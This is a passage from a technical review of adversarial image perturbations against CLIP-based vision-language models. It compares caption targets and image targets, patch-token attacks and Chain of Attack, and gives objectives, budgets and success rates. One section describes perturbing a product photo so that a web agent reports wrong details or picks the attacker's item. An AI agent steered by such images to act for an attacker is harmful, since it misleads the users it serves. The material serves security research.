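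CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in LLaVA, produces 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each, or about 262,000 numbers in total. CLIP's loss depends only on the global embedding, so it trains the patch tokens only indirectly.

| Victim | What the text module receives |
|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP's image embedding, plus a second embedding from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder |
| ViECap | CLIP's global embedding, plus the names of recognised objects |
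| SmallCap | Patch tokens, plus retrieved captions |
| LLaVA | Patch tokens, passed through a projector |
| BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 | Features that a query module draws from the encoder's tokens |

UniDiffuser uses image embeddings from both CLIP and an autoencoder. According to *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (2023), which introduced the model, the autoencoder's embedding is enough to reconstruct the picture, and CLIP's helps the model capture the picture's meaning when it writes a caption. An attack on CLIP probably changes the embedding that matters more for the caption, while the autoencoder's embedding still represents the original photograph.

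*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patch tokens as the usual input to chat models, including LLaVA. The entries for ViECap and SmallCap come from general knowledge of their designs and are less certain. Both models use CLIP ViT-B/32, as UniDiffuser does. SmallCap also uses a global embedding to look up the captions in its prompt, so it is not purely a patch-token model.

### Where a caption can be matched

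Write T_l(x)ᵢ for the vector that belongs to square i of image x after layer l of the image encoder. An attacker with a target picture p can choose any layer and maximise

Σᵢ cos( T_l(x_adv)ᵢ , T_l(p)ᵢ )

A caption c has no corresponding T_l(c). CLIP's text encoder has its own layers, but the training loss compares only the final outputs of the two encoders, so intermediate vectors from one can't be meaningfully compared with those from the other. An attack can therefore match an image to a caption only in the final shared space.

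Image targets have an advantage that would remain even if the modality gap disappeared. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so if the altered photograph matched the target picture exactly at layer l, it would also match at every later layer. A victim model with that encoder would then receive the same input as it would from the target picture, whichever of those layers it read. Matching the global embedding gives no such guarantee, because very different sets of patch tokens can produce the same global embedding. Real attacks never match exactly, so this argument does not measure how much an attacker gains in practice.

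Nie and colleagues found a partial way round the restriction. Their attack uses the value vectors in the encoder's last attention block, which are what the attention step adds up. The class token's share of that sum goes on to form the global embedding, so each value vector is roughly one square's contribution to it. Applying CLIP's final matrix P to a value vector vᵢ therefore gives something that can be compared with a text embedding. For an attack that turns a dog into a cat, the objective is

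maximise Σᵢ [ cos(P vᵢ, g("cat")) − cos(P vᵢ, g("dog")) ]

where the sum includes only the squares that resemble "dog" most. In their example image, the best-matching value vector had a cosine of 0.28 with "dog", compared with 0.22 for the best-matching patch token. For "horse", the figures were 0.33 and 0.25. These are similar to the cosines between whole photographs and their captions.

The text target worked much better on value vectors than it does on the global embedding. With a single surrogate, it averaged 0.28 on InternVL's descriptions and 0.21 on those of DeepSeek-VL, another open chat model. Both averages were more than twice the ordinary image target's and at least five times the ordinary caption target's. But Nie and colleagues' attack also crops the image at random, pushes away the old object and selects which squares to change, so the improvement can't all be attributed to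 the value vectors.

Their controls separate some of these effects. Replacing value vectors with patch tokens, with everything else unchanged, made the attack do worse on every victim model. When they used several surrogates and stopped selecting squares, the average on DeepSeek-VL's questions fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

A caption can be matched square by square, but only at the end of the encoder. It supplies the same vector for every selected square, whereas a picture supplies a different one for each, so an attack could use a picture to put a lion on the left and a zebra on the right. Nie and colleagues didn't test a picture target on the value vectors, so their results don't show which kind of target would do better there.

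### Patch tokens against the class token

Mei and colleagues measured how much the choice of vector matters on LLaVA-1.5. Their untargeted attack starts from a clean photograph and uses the victim's own image encoder to push the chosen vectors away from their original values. In the table, CIDEr measures how well the model's captions agree with human-written ones, and POPE tests whether the model can tell which objects are present. Lower scores mean more damage, and each cell gives the results for perturbation budgets of 2 and 4, in that order.

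| Vectors attacked | Captions (CIDEr) | Question accuracy | POPE (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 / 25.5 | 56.0 / 50.0 | 69.4 / 59.1 |
| Class token and patch tokens | 22.0 / 10.5 | 46.4 / 42.0 | 59.2 / 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 / 7.1 | 42.9 / 38.4 | 47.5 / 42.8 |

Attacking the patch tokens did the most damage on all three tests, and adding the class token to the objective made the attack weaker. Attacking the class token still cut the caption score by 78% at a budget of 4, even though LLaVA doesn't use that token. The same layers produce the patch tokens and the class token, so it is hard to disturb one without disturbing the other.

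Mei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the difference. They assume that attention spreads evenly over the n squares. A change aimed at the class token then reaches each patch token by three routes: through the class token, through the other patch tokens and through the square's own vector. Each route carries about 1/n of the change. Adding the three and combining all n squares gives

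(size of the change in the patch tokens) / (size of the change in the class token) ≤ about 3/√n

For ViT-L/14, n is 256 and the bound is about 0.19. The 3 in the formula is based on the assumption that the matrix producing the value vectors stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 1. The paper's measured factor for LLaVA is 1.23, which raises the bound to about 0.25 under the same formula.

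The proof covers one attention layer and starts from changes to the tokens, whereas an attacker changes pixels, and those changes pass through every layer. The proof also assumes that attention is spread evenly, which is doubtful because *Grounding-Driven Attack* shows a CLIP encoder concentrating its attention on a small set of squares. The bound helps explain the direction of the result but not its size.

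A second argument concerns the step after the encoder. If the projector is a single linear layer, it multiplies the size of any change in the patch tokens by at least its smallest singular value, which Mei and colleagues put at about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5. Most of the change should therefore reach the language model. A query module offers no such guarantee, because it condenses the tokens and may discard the part that changed.

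Results on other victim models are mixed. On MiniGPT-4, the class-token attack lowered the CIDEr score from 94.0 to 5.4 and the patch-token attack lowered it to 10.0, although the two attacks were about equal on other caption measures. On mPLUG-Owl2, another open chat model, the class-token attack lowered the score from 139.2 to 71.6 and the patch-token attack lowered it to 40.4. (These figures come from the paper's table and differ from those in its text.) The query module is unlikely to explain why the class-token attack did so well on MiniGPT-4, since mPLUG-Owl2 also condenses its patch tokens with learned queries.

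Attacking the patch tokens also does not make an image transfer well to other encoders. Images computed on standard CLIP at a budget of 8 cut LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 3.7. When LLaVA used FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks, the score fell only from 102.4 to 100.4. Qwen-VL's encoder is a much larger CLIP model, and its score dropped only from 138.5 to 131.2, even at a budget of 16.

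These results apply only partly to targeted attacks, because a targeted attack has to give the patch tokens particular content, while an untargeted one only has to scramble them. The class-token results show that an attack on the global embedding reaches the patch tokens, but not that it can make them represent a particular scene, such as a bathroom. Mei and colleagues tested one text-based objective, which left a CIDEr score of 41.8, compared with 25.2 for an image-based objective on the class token. But the text was the user's instruction, which does not describe the picture, so the comparison provides little evidence about captions.

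### Using the caption to find the right squares

*Grounding-Driven Attack* uses a caption differently, to decide where to change the image most. It is also untargeted, but its surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, differs from the image encoders of most of its victims. GPT-4o first describes the clean photograph in a short sentence. The attack then chooses where to make the largest changes using scores from a method called Grad-ECLIP, which measure how much each square contributes to the similarity between the photograph and that sentence.

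Encoders and chat models rely on different parts of an image. The researchers compared the most important 20% of squares on pairs of maps, dividing the number of squares in both selections by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. LLaVA's map scored 0.112 against the attention map of its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which is no better than chance. It scored 0.223 against the caption-based map, which is still a modest overlap but suggests that a caption helps to locate the squares that affect the answer.

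The objective has three parts. The first pushes the global embedding away from the caption, the second pushes all the tokens away from their clean values, and the third concentrates on the squares corresponding to each noun phrase. The researchers added these parts one at a time and measured how often a judge decided that the victim's description no longer matched the clean photograph.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
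|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the clean image's tokens | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Also away from the caption | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Also away from each noun phrase's squares | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Also with more change allowed in relevant squares | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

The caption term added about five points on each victim, so it contributed something that the image term lacked. The gain in the last row is harder to interpret because the attack keeps the average perturbation budget at 8 but lets relevant pixels exceed it. At the stated default setting, a pixel with three times the average relevance may change by almost 21. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger changes to the most relevant pixels, which an ordinary budget of 8 would not allow.

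The attack doesn't need a high-quality caption. Replacing GPT-4o's descriptions with BLIP-2's changed the success rate on LLaVA from 55.4% to 55.3%, and including verbs as well as nouns lowered it to 54.3%. CLIP's difficulty with relations between objects hardly matters when the caption is used only to locate the objects.

The same study compared two older attacks, one that pushes the image away from its caption and one that pushes it away from its clean features. On six open victims, their success rates were never more than 3.4 points apart, and each did better on three. When the attacks used three surrogates together and random changes to the input, the caption version led by 6 to 9 points on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. An attack from *Break the Visual Perception* disturbs the patch tokens and the relations between them as well as the overall meaning. It beat both older attacks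 on all six open victims, by 0.8 to 7 points.

Captions therefore don't seem to be at a general disadvantage in untargeted attacks. This fits their poor record as targets, because an untargeted attack can succeed by moving away from a caption in many ways, while a targeted attack has to end somewhere that the victim model interprets correctly.

An image objective also allows a wider choice of surrogates because it needs no text encoder. The researchers tried DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, but the image-based attack computed on it succeeded against LLaVA on only 16.4% of images. They list 16.0% for the caption-based attack but don't explain how it ran without a text encoder.

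### Does this account for which victims moved?

At first sight, the results fit well with what each victim model reads from the encoder. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the caption target clearly worked only on UniDiffuser, which uses CLIP's image embedding. The image target also shifted the outputs of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, but neither target shifted LLaVA's.

Xie and colleagues provide a better test because they used one surrogate throughout and three of their victims apparently share an image encoder. On SmallCap, which uses patch tokens, the caption target had less than a third as many full hits as on ViECap or UniDiffuser, while the image target had more than half as many. A target picture's global embedding comes from a real set of patch tokens, so moving toward it may also bring the photograph's patch tokens closer to that set. Moving toward a caption's embedding need not have this effect,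 because it doesn't come from patch tokens. However, the three models also differ in how they write captions, and a single patch-token model is weak evidence.

The choice of surrogate explains some of the other differences better. BLIP-2 reads the same features in every study, yet both targets worked far better when attackers used its own encoder. The ordinary image target matches only the global embedding, but it also succeeded on most images against LLaVA when Wang, Luo and colleagues used LLaVA's own encoder. Reading patch tokens evidently doesn't protect a model when the encoders match. *Grounding-Driven Attack* kept LLaVA as the victim and varied only the surrogate. Its success rate fell from 55.4% with CLIP ViT-L/14 to 36.6% with ViT-B/16 and 34.2% with SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss.

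The part of the encoder that a victim model reads also poorly predicts how far the image target leads the caption target. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' results, the lead was about twice as large on UniDiffuser as on BLIP-2, and larger still on LLaVA. If it came mainly from reaching the patch tokens, it should be smallest on UniDiffuser, where both targets act on a vector that the model uses. Patch tokens may account for some of the extra lead on LLaVA, but most of the lead on UniDiffuser must have another cause, and the most likely one is the modality gap.

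## When do caption targets transfer?

Caption targets have worked well in two kinds of attack. The first rewards similarity to the target caption and penalises similarity to text that names what the attacker wants to hide. The second is aimed at systems that compare embeddings without describing the image, such as search engines.

### Web agents and the unwanted caption

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked web agents, which are chat models that use websites on a person's behalf. They wrote 200 tasks for a test environment with a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, and can alter only one picture, changing each colour value by at most 16. That picture fills less than 5% of the agent's screenshot. A typical goal is to make the agent report the wrong colour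 for a product or choose the attacker's item.

The attacker can't see inside the agent's language model, so four CLIP models serve as surrogates. Write c for the wanted caption, c₀ for the unwanted one, and fₖ and gₖ for the encoders of the kth CLIP model. The objective is

maximise Σₖ [ fₖ(x_adv)·gₖ(c) − fₖ(x_adv)·gₖ(c₀) ]

In one of their examples, c is "a white cellphone" and c₀ is "a black cellphone". For a few targets they left c₀ out.

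One version of the agent had GPT-4o caption the pictures, then used the captions along with the screenshot. Under attack, 38% of these captions were adversarial, meaning that an agent that followed them perfectly would have done what the attacker wanted. The agent actually did so in 19% of tasks, compared with 10% for an agent without captions.

The 38% figure is the best measure of transfer here because the other two also depend on how much the agent relies on the text it reads. When the attacker had full access to a separate captioning model, 92% of that model's captions contained the attacker's target text, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks.

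The picture's small size on the screen partly explains the 10%. Wu and colleagues placed an altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that matched the target caption. The model picked the altered picture 29% of the time when it was 128 pixels wide on a 2,048-pixel page, and 55% of the time when it was 256 pixels wide on a 512-pixel page. Adding text that described the original pictures lowered these rates to 13% and 38%.

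An appendix separates the parts of the attack. The measure is how often GPT-4V wrote a caption equivalent to the target text:

| Version of the attack | Target caption produced |
|---|---|
| Four CLIP models, with the unwanted caption | 71% |
| Four CLIP models, without the unwanted caption | 46% |
| One CLIP model, with the unwanted caption | 9% to 31%, depending on the model |

Subtracting the unwanted caption added 25 points, and using four surrogates instead of the best single surrogate added 40. Even without subtraction, an ordinary caption target transferred to a closed model on almost half the images.

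That is far better than the image target did in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests, where attacks using three CLIP surrogates and the same budget never got GPT-4o to mention the target. But Wu and colleagues used short phrases instead of full captions, and they borrowed techniques designed for attacking several models at once. They also computed the alteration at a reduced resolution, which they found essential. They argue that a larger image gives the optimiser more pixels to adjust and so more room to overfit to CLIP. They never tested an image target under these conditions, so it might have done even better.

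### Why subtraction might help

The toy example from the discussion of the modality gap suggests a reason. Its target caption was t = 0.8 m_T + 0.6 s, where m_T is the direction shared by all texts and s is the wanted content. A caption of the original photograph would be t₀ = 0.8 m_T + 0.6 s₀. Subtracting it removes the shared direction:

t − t₀ = 0.6 s − 0.6 s₀ = i₁ − i₀

The right-hand side is the target picture's embedding minus the original photograph's embedding, i₀. Only the part of this pull at right angles to i₀ can move the embedding, and subtracting i₀ doesn't change that part. The first pull is therefore the same as an image target's, and the attacker can produce it with two sentences instead of a target picture.

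If the embedding can move freely, both attacks first follow the same arc from the original photograph to the target picture. The image-target attack stops at the target picture because its similarity can't rise above 1. The subtraction objective is only 0.36 there and keeps rising to 0.85, where the embedding is (s − s₀)/√2. By then the embedding's cosine with the target picture has fallen to 0.42, below the unaltered photograph's 0.64. A subtraction attack that runs too long could therefore overshoot the target picture.

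This result is derived from a simplified model and not from experiments. It requires the gap to be a constant offset, which has some support. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) found that a constant vector approximates the gap, particularly when averaged over classes, and that this vector is at right angles to the directions in which images and texts vary. But *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that image and text embeddings stay separate even after their averages are moved together.

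The derivation also requires a caption's content to point in the same direction as its picture's content, and here it does badly. Published averages allow a rough check. A picture and its own caption had a cosine of 0.313 in Zhao and colleagues' data, and an unrelated pair had 0.142. Two MS-COCO photographs have a cosine of about 0.47, and two unrelated captions have one of about 0.45. The cosine between t − t₀ and i₁ − i₀ is then

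2 × (0.313 − 0.142) / (1.05 × 1.03) ≈ 0.32

where 1.05 and 1.03 are the lengths of the two differences. In the toy example this cosine is 1. The same averages give a cosine of about 0.28 between the first pulls of an ordinary caption target and an image target, and subtraction leaves that figure almost unchanged. It removes the offset, but it also brings in the second caption's own mismatch with its picture.

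If subtraction helps real attacks, the main reason is more likely that it stops rewarding the image for moving toward text in general than that it gives a better starting direction. An ordinary caption target keeps rewarding that movement long after the image has outscored a real picture of the scene. Penalizing the old content may also help, as Wu and colleagues expected. Their comparison can't separate the two effects, because their unwanted captions mostly name what the photograph shows. The obvious control is to subtract an unrelated caption, which would remove the reward for moving toward text without pushing the old content away.

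People who edit images with CLIP ran into a similar problem earlier. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) describes a method for retraining an image generator from a text description, for example to turn cats into dogs. When the training pulled every picture toward one fixed text embedding, it produced adversarial solutions, and eventually all the pictures collapsed into a single region of the space. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) describes such solutions as meaningless pixel-level changes that fool CLIP. Both papers use a directional objective instead, which compares the change in the image with the change in the text:

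maximise cos( f(x_new) − f(x), g(c) − g(c₀) )

In the toy example, this objective reaches its maximum of 1 exactly at the target picture, so optimizing it wouldn't overshoot. These results come from image generators rather than small pixel changes to a photograph, but they support the idea that shortcuts are more likely when the target is a single text embedding than when it is the difference between two texts.

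### Class names against image classifiers

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used the directional objective to attack mostly ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder. The attacker knows the class names and has one CLIP model and a public collection of images from other classes. From these, the attacker computes a single pattern that, when added to any photograph, should make it look like the target class, such as a hen.

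For each training image, the attack measures how the pattern changes the image embedding. It compares this change with the difference between the text embeddings of the target class and the image's own label. It repeats the comparison with each other class name in place of the target, and the loss falls as the target's score rises relative to the others. The attack also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the images so that the pattern can't depend on exact pixel positions.

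At a budget of 32, twice the one Wu and colleagues used, the pattern turned photographs into the target class 69.7% of the time, averaged over seven families of ImageNet classifiers. Three earlier attacks that used the same CLIP model as their surrogate managed 9% to 28%. Xu and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version of the attack | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
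| Full attack | 78% | 66% | 85% | 63% |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 67% | 45% | 71% | 49% |
| Without the other class names | 20% | 16% | 25% | 14% |
| Without random transformations | 2% | 0.4% | 12% | 6% |

This ablation comes closest to testing the derivation, but it doesn't isolate the offset. Taking differences between text embeddings cancels what all texts share. Rewarding the target for scoring higher than the other class names does the same, because it amounts to subtracting an average of their embeddings. Xu and colleagues remove only one of these components at a time and don't report a version without both.

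The other class names also seem to help separate the target from similar classes. ImageNet has many similar classes, and a pattern made only to resemble "hen" might equally resemble "rooster" or "partridge". On CIFAR-10, which has ten dissimilar classes, dropping the other names caused a loss of only 13 to 28 points, compared with 50 to 60 on ImageNet. Much of the ImageNet loss therefore probably comes from confusion between similar classes.

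The random transformations mattered most, and they don't involve text. Because of them, the pattern must rely on features that survive small changes to the image, and another network is more likely to respond to such features.

Xu and colleagues also compared text and image targets by replacing the text embeddings with embeddings of 1 to 16 photographs per class. With a ResNet-50 as the victim, class names matched or beat 16 photographs per class on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Text has done as well as images in few other direct comparisons. A class name is an unusually good target here because the classifier learned to put every kind of hen, for example, under one label, and 16 photographs show only some of them.

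The result reversed on a collection of celebrity faces. One photograph of each person worked better than the person's name, and four raised the success rate above 90%. CLIP's text encoder evidently carries too little information about what these people look like.

The same kind of pattern also affected chat models. With a hen as the target and a budget of 16, Claude-3.5 named only the hen for 52 of 100 photographs, GPT-4 for 34 and GPT-4o for 16. Xu and colleagues also count answers that mention both the hen and the original object, which raises the rates to 80%, 64% and 54%. For another 24 photographs, GPT-4o mentioned both but described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer. This suggests the pattern contained something hen-like, unlike the perturbations in Zhao and colleagues' study, which captioning models didn't connect with the target at all.

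Text has contributed less to untargeted attacks on classifiers. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) describes a network trained to produce perturbations that disturb the middle layers of a surrogate classifier. An added loss term pulls the image's CLIP embedding toward the name of a wrong class and away from the name of the right one. On classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, the attack reduced accuracy from about 91% to 51% without text and to 47% with it. Replacing the phrase "a photo of a" before the class name with learned vectors lowered accuracy to 44%.

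The push away from the right class may have contributed little. It acts only when the distance between image and text is below 1, which requires a cosine similarity above 0.5. Ordinary images rarely score above 0.4 even with a fitting caption, so the push would start only after the attack had already moved the image much closer to the texts.

### Systems that compare embeddings

CLIP can classify images without extra training. It embeds a list of labels and picks the label k with the highest similarity

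f(x)·g(yₖ)

to the image. A search engine built on such embeddings ranks its results in the same way. A caption target maximises this very quantity for the attacker's label, so success on the surrogate is also success at the task. Moving the image toward text in general does no harm, because it raises the scores of all the labels together. It doesn't matter either that the embedding ends up where no photograph would lie, since no later network has to interpret it.

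*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) tested caption targets on several models, including ImageBind, which places images, sounds and texts in a single embedding space. Before the attack, ImageBind's average cosine similarity was 0.29 between an image and its own label and 0.09 between an image and a random label. With full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 1, the attack raised the average for random labels to 0.57, and ImageBind assigned the attacker's label to 93% of images. At budgets of 4 or more, it did so for all images.

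The attack also transferred, but only between related encoders. ImageBind builds on a vision-transformer version of CLIP, and images computed on another such version fooled it every time. AudioCLIP builds on a ResNet version, and images computed on another ResNet version fooled it 88% of the time. Between the two families, the attack succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. Images computed using one CLIP model of each type together fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time. The AudioCLIP results are for a partly trained version that had stayed close to CLIP, and the attack didn't transfer to the fully trained one.

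Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, a closed embedding service from Amazon. Only 3% of the images transferred directly. A search that repeatedly queried Titan succeeded on 30%, and on 42% when it started from the transferred images. A caption target therefore needs a related surrogate even when the victim only compares embeddings.

Generating a picture from an embedding requires a closer match to the target than choosing a label does. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only queries, a cosine similarity of 0.26 was enough to change its label for 98% of images, but a generator that makes pictures from ImageBind embeddings almost never produced the target at that similarity. With more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target 38% of the time.

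With full access and a budget of 16, this figure was 64%. For unaltered photographs, the generator's pictures matched the original label only 42% of the time. So a caption target can also control a generative system, at least if the system accepts any kind of embedding. This generator is designed to take both text and image embeddings, so it can still use an image embedding that has moved toward the text embeddings. By contrast, a chat model like LLaVA has learned to use only the embeddings that an image encoder produces.

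### What the successful attacks have in common

Nie and colleagues' attack, which matches text to vectors inside the encoder's last attention block, is another such case. It also subtracts the similarity to the original object's name.

| Attack | What the victim does | Subtracted text | Surrogates | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Describes images, uses websites | An unwanted caption | Four CLIP models | 16 |
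| Nie and colleagues | Describes images, answers questions | The original object's name | Three CLIP models | 16 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mostly classifies images | The image's own label and all other labels | One CLIP model | 32 for classifiers, 16 for chat models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compares embeddings | None in the transfer attack | One or two CLIP models | 16 |

When the victim has to describe or classify an image on its own, all three attacks contrast the target text with another text and try to prevent overfitting. Wu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues combine several surrogates, while Xu and colleagues use strong random transformations. When Nie and colleagues replaced a single surrogate with three others, their average score on image descriptions rose by half on GPT-4o, nearly doubled on InternVL and more than doubled on DeepSeek-VL. It fell slightly on LLaVA, from 0.55 to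 0.50, because the single surrogate had been LLaVA's own encoder.

The targets are also short, usually the name of one thing or a brief phrase. Most of the direct comparisons in which caption targets lost used a full sentence, one surrogate, no subtraction and a budget of 8. They show that the simplest caption target is weak, but not how a well-built caption attack would compare with an equally well-built image attack.

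Nie and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Across four victims, their text-guided attack averaged 0.57 on descriptions and 0.56 on questions. Li and colleagues' attack, which matches random crops to a target picture and also used several surrogates, averaged 0.45 and 0.41. But the test scored attacks on replacing one object, and only the text-guided attack concentrated on the part of the image showing that object. The difference in scores may therefore come more from where each attack changed the image than from what it used as a target.

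### What a caption can name

An attacker who uses a caption target doesn't have to find or generate a target picture. Some targets may have no suitable picture. Zhang and colleagues, for example, altered an image of a painting by René Magritte to match his remark "Everything we see hides another thing", which doesn't describe any particular scene.

A caption can also single out one property. If the attacker wants a black phone to pass for a white one, subtracting the embedding of "a black cellphone" from that of "a white cellphone" mostly removes the phone and leaves the colour. To isolate the colour with a picture, the attacker would need a copy of the original photograph edited to change only the phone's colour.

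There is still little evidence for this advantage. Wu and colleagues used several colour pairs, including a red vehicle against "silver. blue. dark", but did not report separate success rates for them. Nie and colleagues present their attack, which needs only a source text and a target text, as a way to change one chosen concept. However, their tests always replaced one object with a visibly different one and never changed a colour alone. Cao and colleagues' results fit the idea better. Caption targets did at least as well as image targets on their questions about single details, but those questions mix colours with other properties.

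Naming a colour also doesn't specify which object should have it. In a photograph of two phones, the attack could turn the wrong one white because CLIP links colours to objects only weakly. Nie and colleagues' method changes only the squares that match the source text, which should reduce that risk when the objects have different names, but it can't distinguish between two phones.

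## What does mixing image and caption targets add?

An attacker who has both a target image and a target caption can alter a photograph so that its embedding moves toward a blend of the two targets' embeddings. The best-known attack of this kind, Chain of Attack by Xie and colleagues, had a higher response score than the ordinary image target on all five victim models they tested, but the blend accounts for only a small part of the gain.

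### How Chain of Attack works

The attack starts with two pairs of an image and a caption. The original pair is the clean photograph x and a description t₀ of it, written by a chat model. The target pair is a shortened MS-COCO caption c and a picture p that Stable Diffusion generates from it. The attack turns each pair into a single vector, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

v_target = α f(p) + (1 − α) g(c)

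v_orig = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(t₀)

At each step, ClipCap, a small captioning model, writes a new caption t for the altered image as it currently stands. The attack blends this caption with the image in the same way:

v_adv = α f(x_adv) + (1 − α) g(t)

It then scales all three vectors to length 1 and changes the pixels to

maximise v_adv·v_target − β v_adv·v_orig

where β, also between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for staying similar to the original pair. (The published objective adds a margin and a floor at zero, which stop the updates if the value falls too low but otherwise don't affect their direction.) The attack uses the same surrogate, budget and number of steps as the two ordinary targets did in the earlier comparison.

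ClipCap's captions show how the image changes during the attack. In one run, the photograph showed chickens and the target was a vase of flowers. The captions went from "Rooster in the garden" to "A girl with flowers" and ended with "Flowers in a vase by person".

### What the repeated captions do

ClipCap returns words, and the attack feeds them into CLIP's text encoder as a new input. Xie and colleagues' pseudocode shows that no gradient passes through the choice of words. Within each step, g(t) is therefore constant, and the attack can't compute which pixel changes would move ClipCap's caption closer to the target.

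The current caption can still influence the image, but only because the attack scales v_adv to length 1. Leave out the penalty for a moment, and ignore any pull along f(x_adv) itself, which can't move an embedding of fixed length. The pull on the image embedding is then in the direction

v_target − k g(t), with k = (1 − α)(v_adv·v_target) / |v_adv|²

where |v_adv| is the length before scaling. Without the scaling, the second term disappears and ClipCap has no effect at all. The algorithm listing in the supplement does omit it, but the pseudocode includes it.

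Early in the attack, ClipCap's caption still describes the original photograph, so the formula subtracts an unwanted caption, much as Wu and colleagues did on purpose. Given the average CLIP cosines quoted earlier, this subtraction starts at a little under half the strength of the pull toward the wanted caption.

The effect is different once ClipCap outputs the target caption. The text parts of v_adv and v_target are then identical, so the two vectors match perfectly when f(x_adv) equals f(p). The attack is then effectively an image-target attack, however small α is. The penalty moves this end point somewhat, but the caption's influence still weakens as ClipCap's output approaches the target caption.

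In the formula, α can't be 0 because the blend would then consist only of ClipCap's text, and no gradient would reach the image.

This account comes from the equations, not from an experiment. One way to test it would be to keep the original photograph's caption fixed throughout the attack. If the response score stayed the same, the subtraction would explain the score and the attacker would not need the captioner.

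### The best weight depends on the victim

Xie and colleagues tried five weights on four victims. A higher α gives more weight to the picture, and the cells are response scores:

| Victim | α = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.806 | 0.821 | **0.823** |
| SmallCap | 0.667 | **0.672** | 0.668 | 0.638 | 0.592 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.725 | 0.740 | 0.749 | **0.752** | 0.712 |
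| LLaVA-7B | 0.454 | 0.457 | **0.487** | 0.462 | 0.454 |

Attacks on ViECap worked best with nearly all the weight on the caption. This makes sense because ViECap learned to write captions by reconstructing sentences from their CLIP text embeddings, without images, so an image embedding that has moved toward the texts should suit it. Attacks on SmallCap, which uses patch tokens, worked best with most of the weight on the image and scored 0.080 lower when the weight shifted to the caption.

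The peak for LLaVA-7B is doubtful. It is at least 0.025 above the scores on either side, and the supplement lists exactly the same scores on all five text encoders for Chain of Attack on GPT-4o. Somebody probably copied one set of results into the wrong table. LLaVA-7B's best weight means little anyway, because hardly any of its answers contained the target content. Raising the budget from 8 to 32 increased the response score by no more than 0.008 on any victim.

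The pseudocode also uses alpha for both the weight and the step size. If the real code did the same, the test varied both at once. The shared name is probably a slip, since the paper gives the step size separately as 1.

How the attackers chose the weight is a more serious concern. The main comparison uses each victim's best score from this table, so the choice of weight depended on that victim's answers. An attacker without access to the victim would have to choose the weight beforehand.

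That advantage is small on average. If an attacker picks the weight that works best on three of these victims and uses it on the fourth, the choice is 0.5 every time, and the average score is only 0.006 lower than with tuning for each victim. At 0.5, the attack still beats the image target on all four. But an attacker who had tested only ViECap and UniDiffuser would have chosen 0.3 and scored 0.638 on SmallCap, below the image target's 0.658.

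### How much comes from the mixture itself?

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on UniDiffuser, adding its parts one at a time. The table also gives the share of full hits, calculated as before.

| Attack | Response score | Full hits |
|---|---|---|
| Image target | 0.700 | 81.6% |
| Mixed target | 0.713 | 82.5% |
| Also a new caption at every step | 0.738 | 84.7% |
| Also a penalty for the original pair | 0.752 | 89.5% |

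On its own, mixing image and caption targets added 0.013 to the response score, a quarter of the total gain, and less than one percentage point to the hits. Repeated captioning added the most to the response score, and the penalty added 4.8 of the 7.9 percentage points gained in hits.

Even the 0.013 is uncertain, because the image target's response score evidently comes from Zhao and colleagues, so the first step of the comparison may also reflect a different surrogate. The success rates don't have this problem, and they show almost no benefit from mixing.

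The ablation adds the penalty for similarity to the original photograph last, after the captions, so it doesn't test an image target with the penalty alone. That version would need no text and might achieve much of the same improvement.

In the weight test, the blended target is almost the same as the caption's embedding at α = 0.1, with a cosine of about 0.995, and equally close to the picture's at α = 0.9. At these two settings, Chain of Attack therefore differs from an ordinary caption or image target mainly in its repeated captioning and its penalty. On ViECap, SmallCap and UniDiffuser, these added 0.034 to 0.056 at α = 0.1 but only 0.009 to 0.025 at α = 0.9. The larger gain near the caption target fits the earlier finding that a caption target improves when the attack also subtracts an unwanted caption, although the shift toward an image target late in the attack could produce the same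 pattern.

The strength of the penalty, β, seems to matter little. When Xie and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9, the response score changed by at most 0.013 on any victim model. They changed the margin at the same time, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of β.

The complete Chain of Attack raised full hits on ViECap from 67.4% with the image target to 97.3%, but on SmallCap only from 42.0% to 47.1%. It also made the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA less accurate at answering questions about text in photographs. Accuracy was 67% on clean images, 55% after the caption target, 42% after the image target and 33% after Chain of Attack. Because that test counts any loss of accuracy, the result shows more disruption but doesn't show better control over the answer.

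### A second group found less benefit

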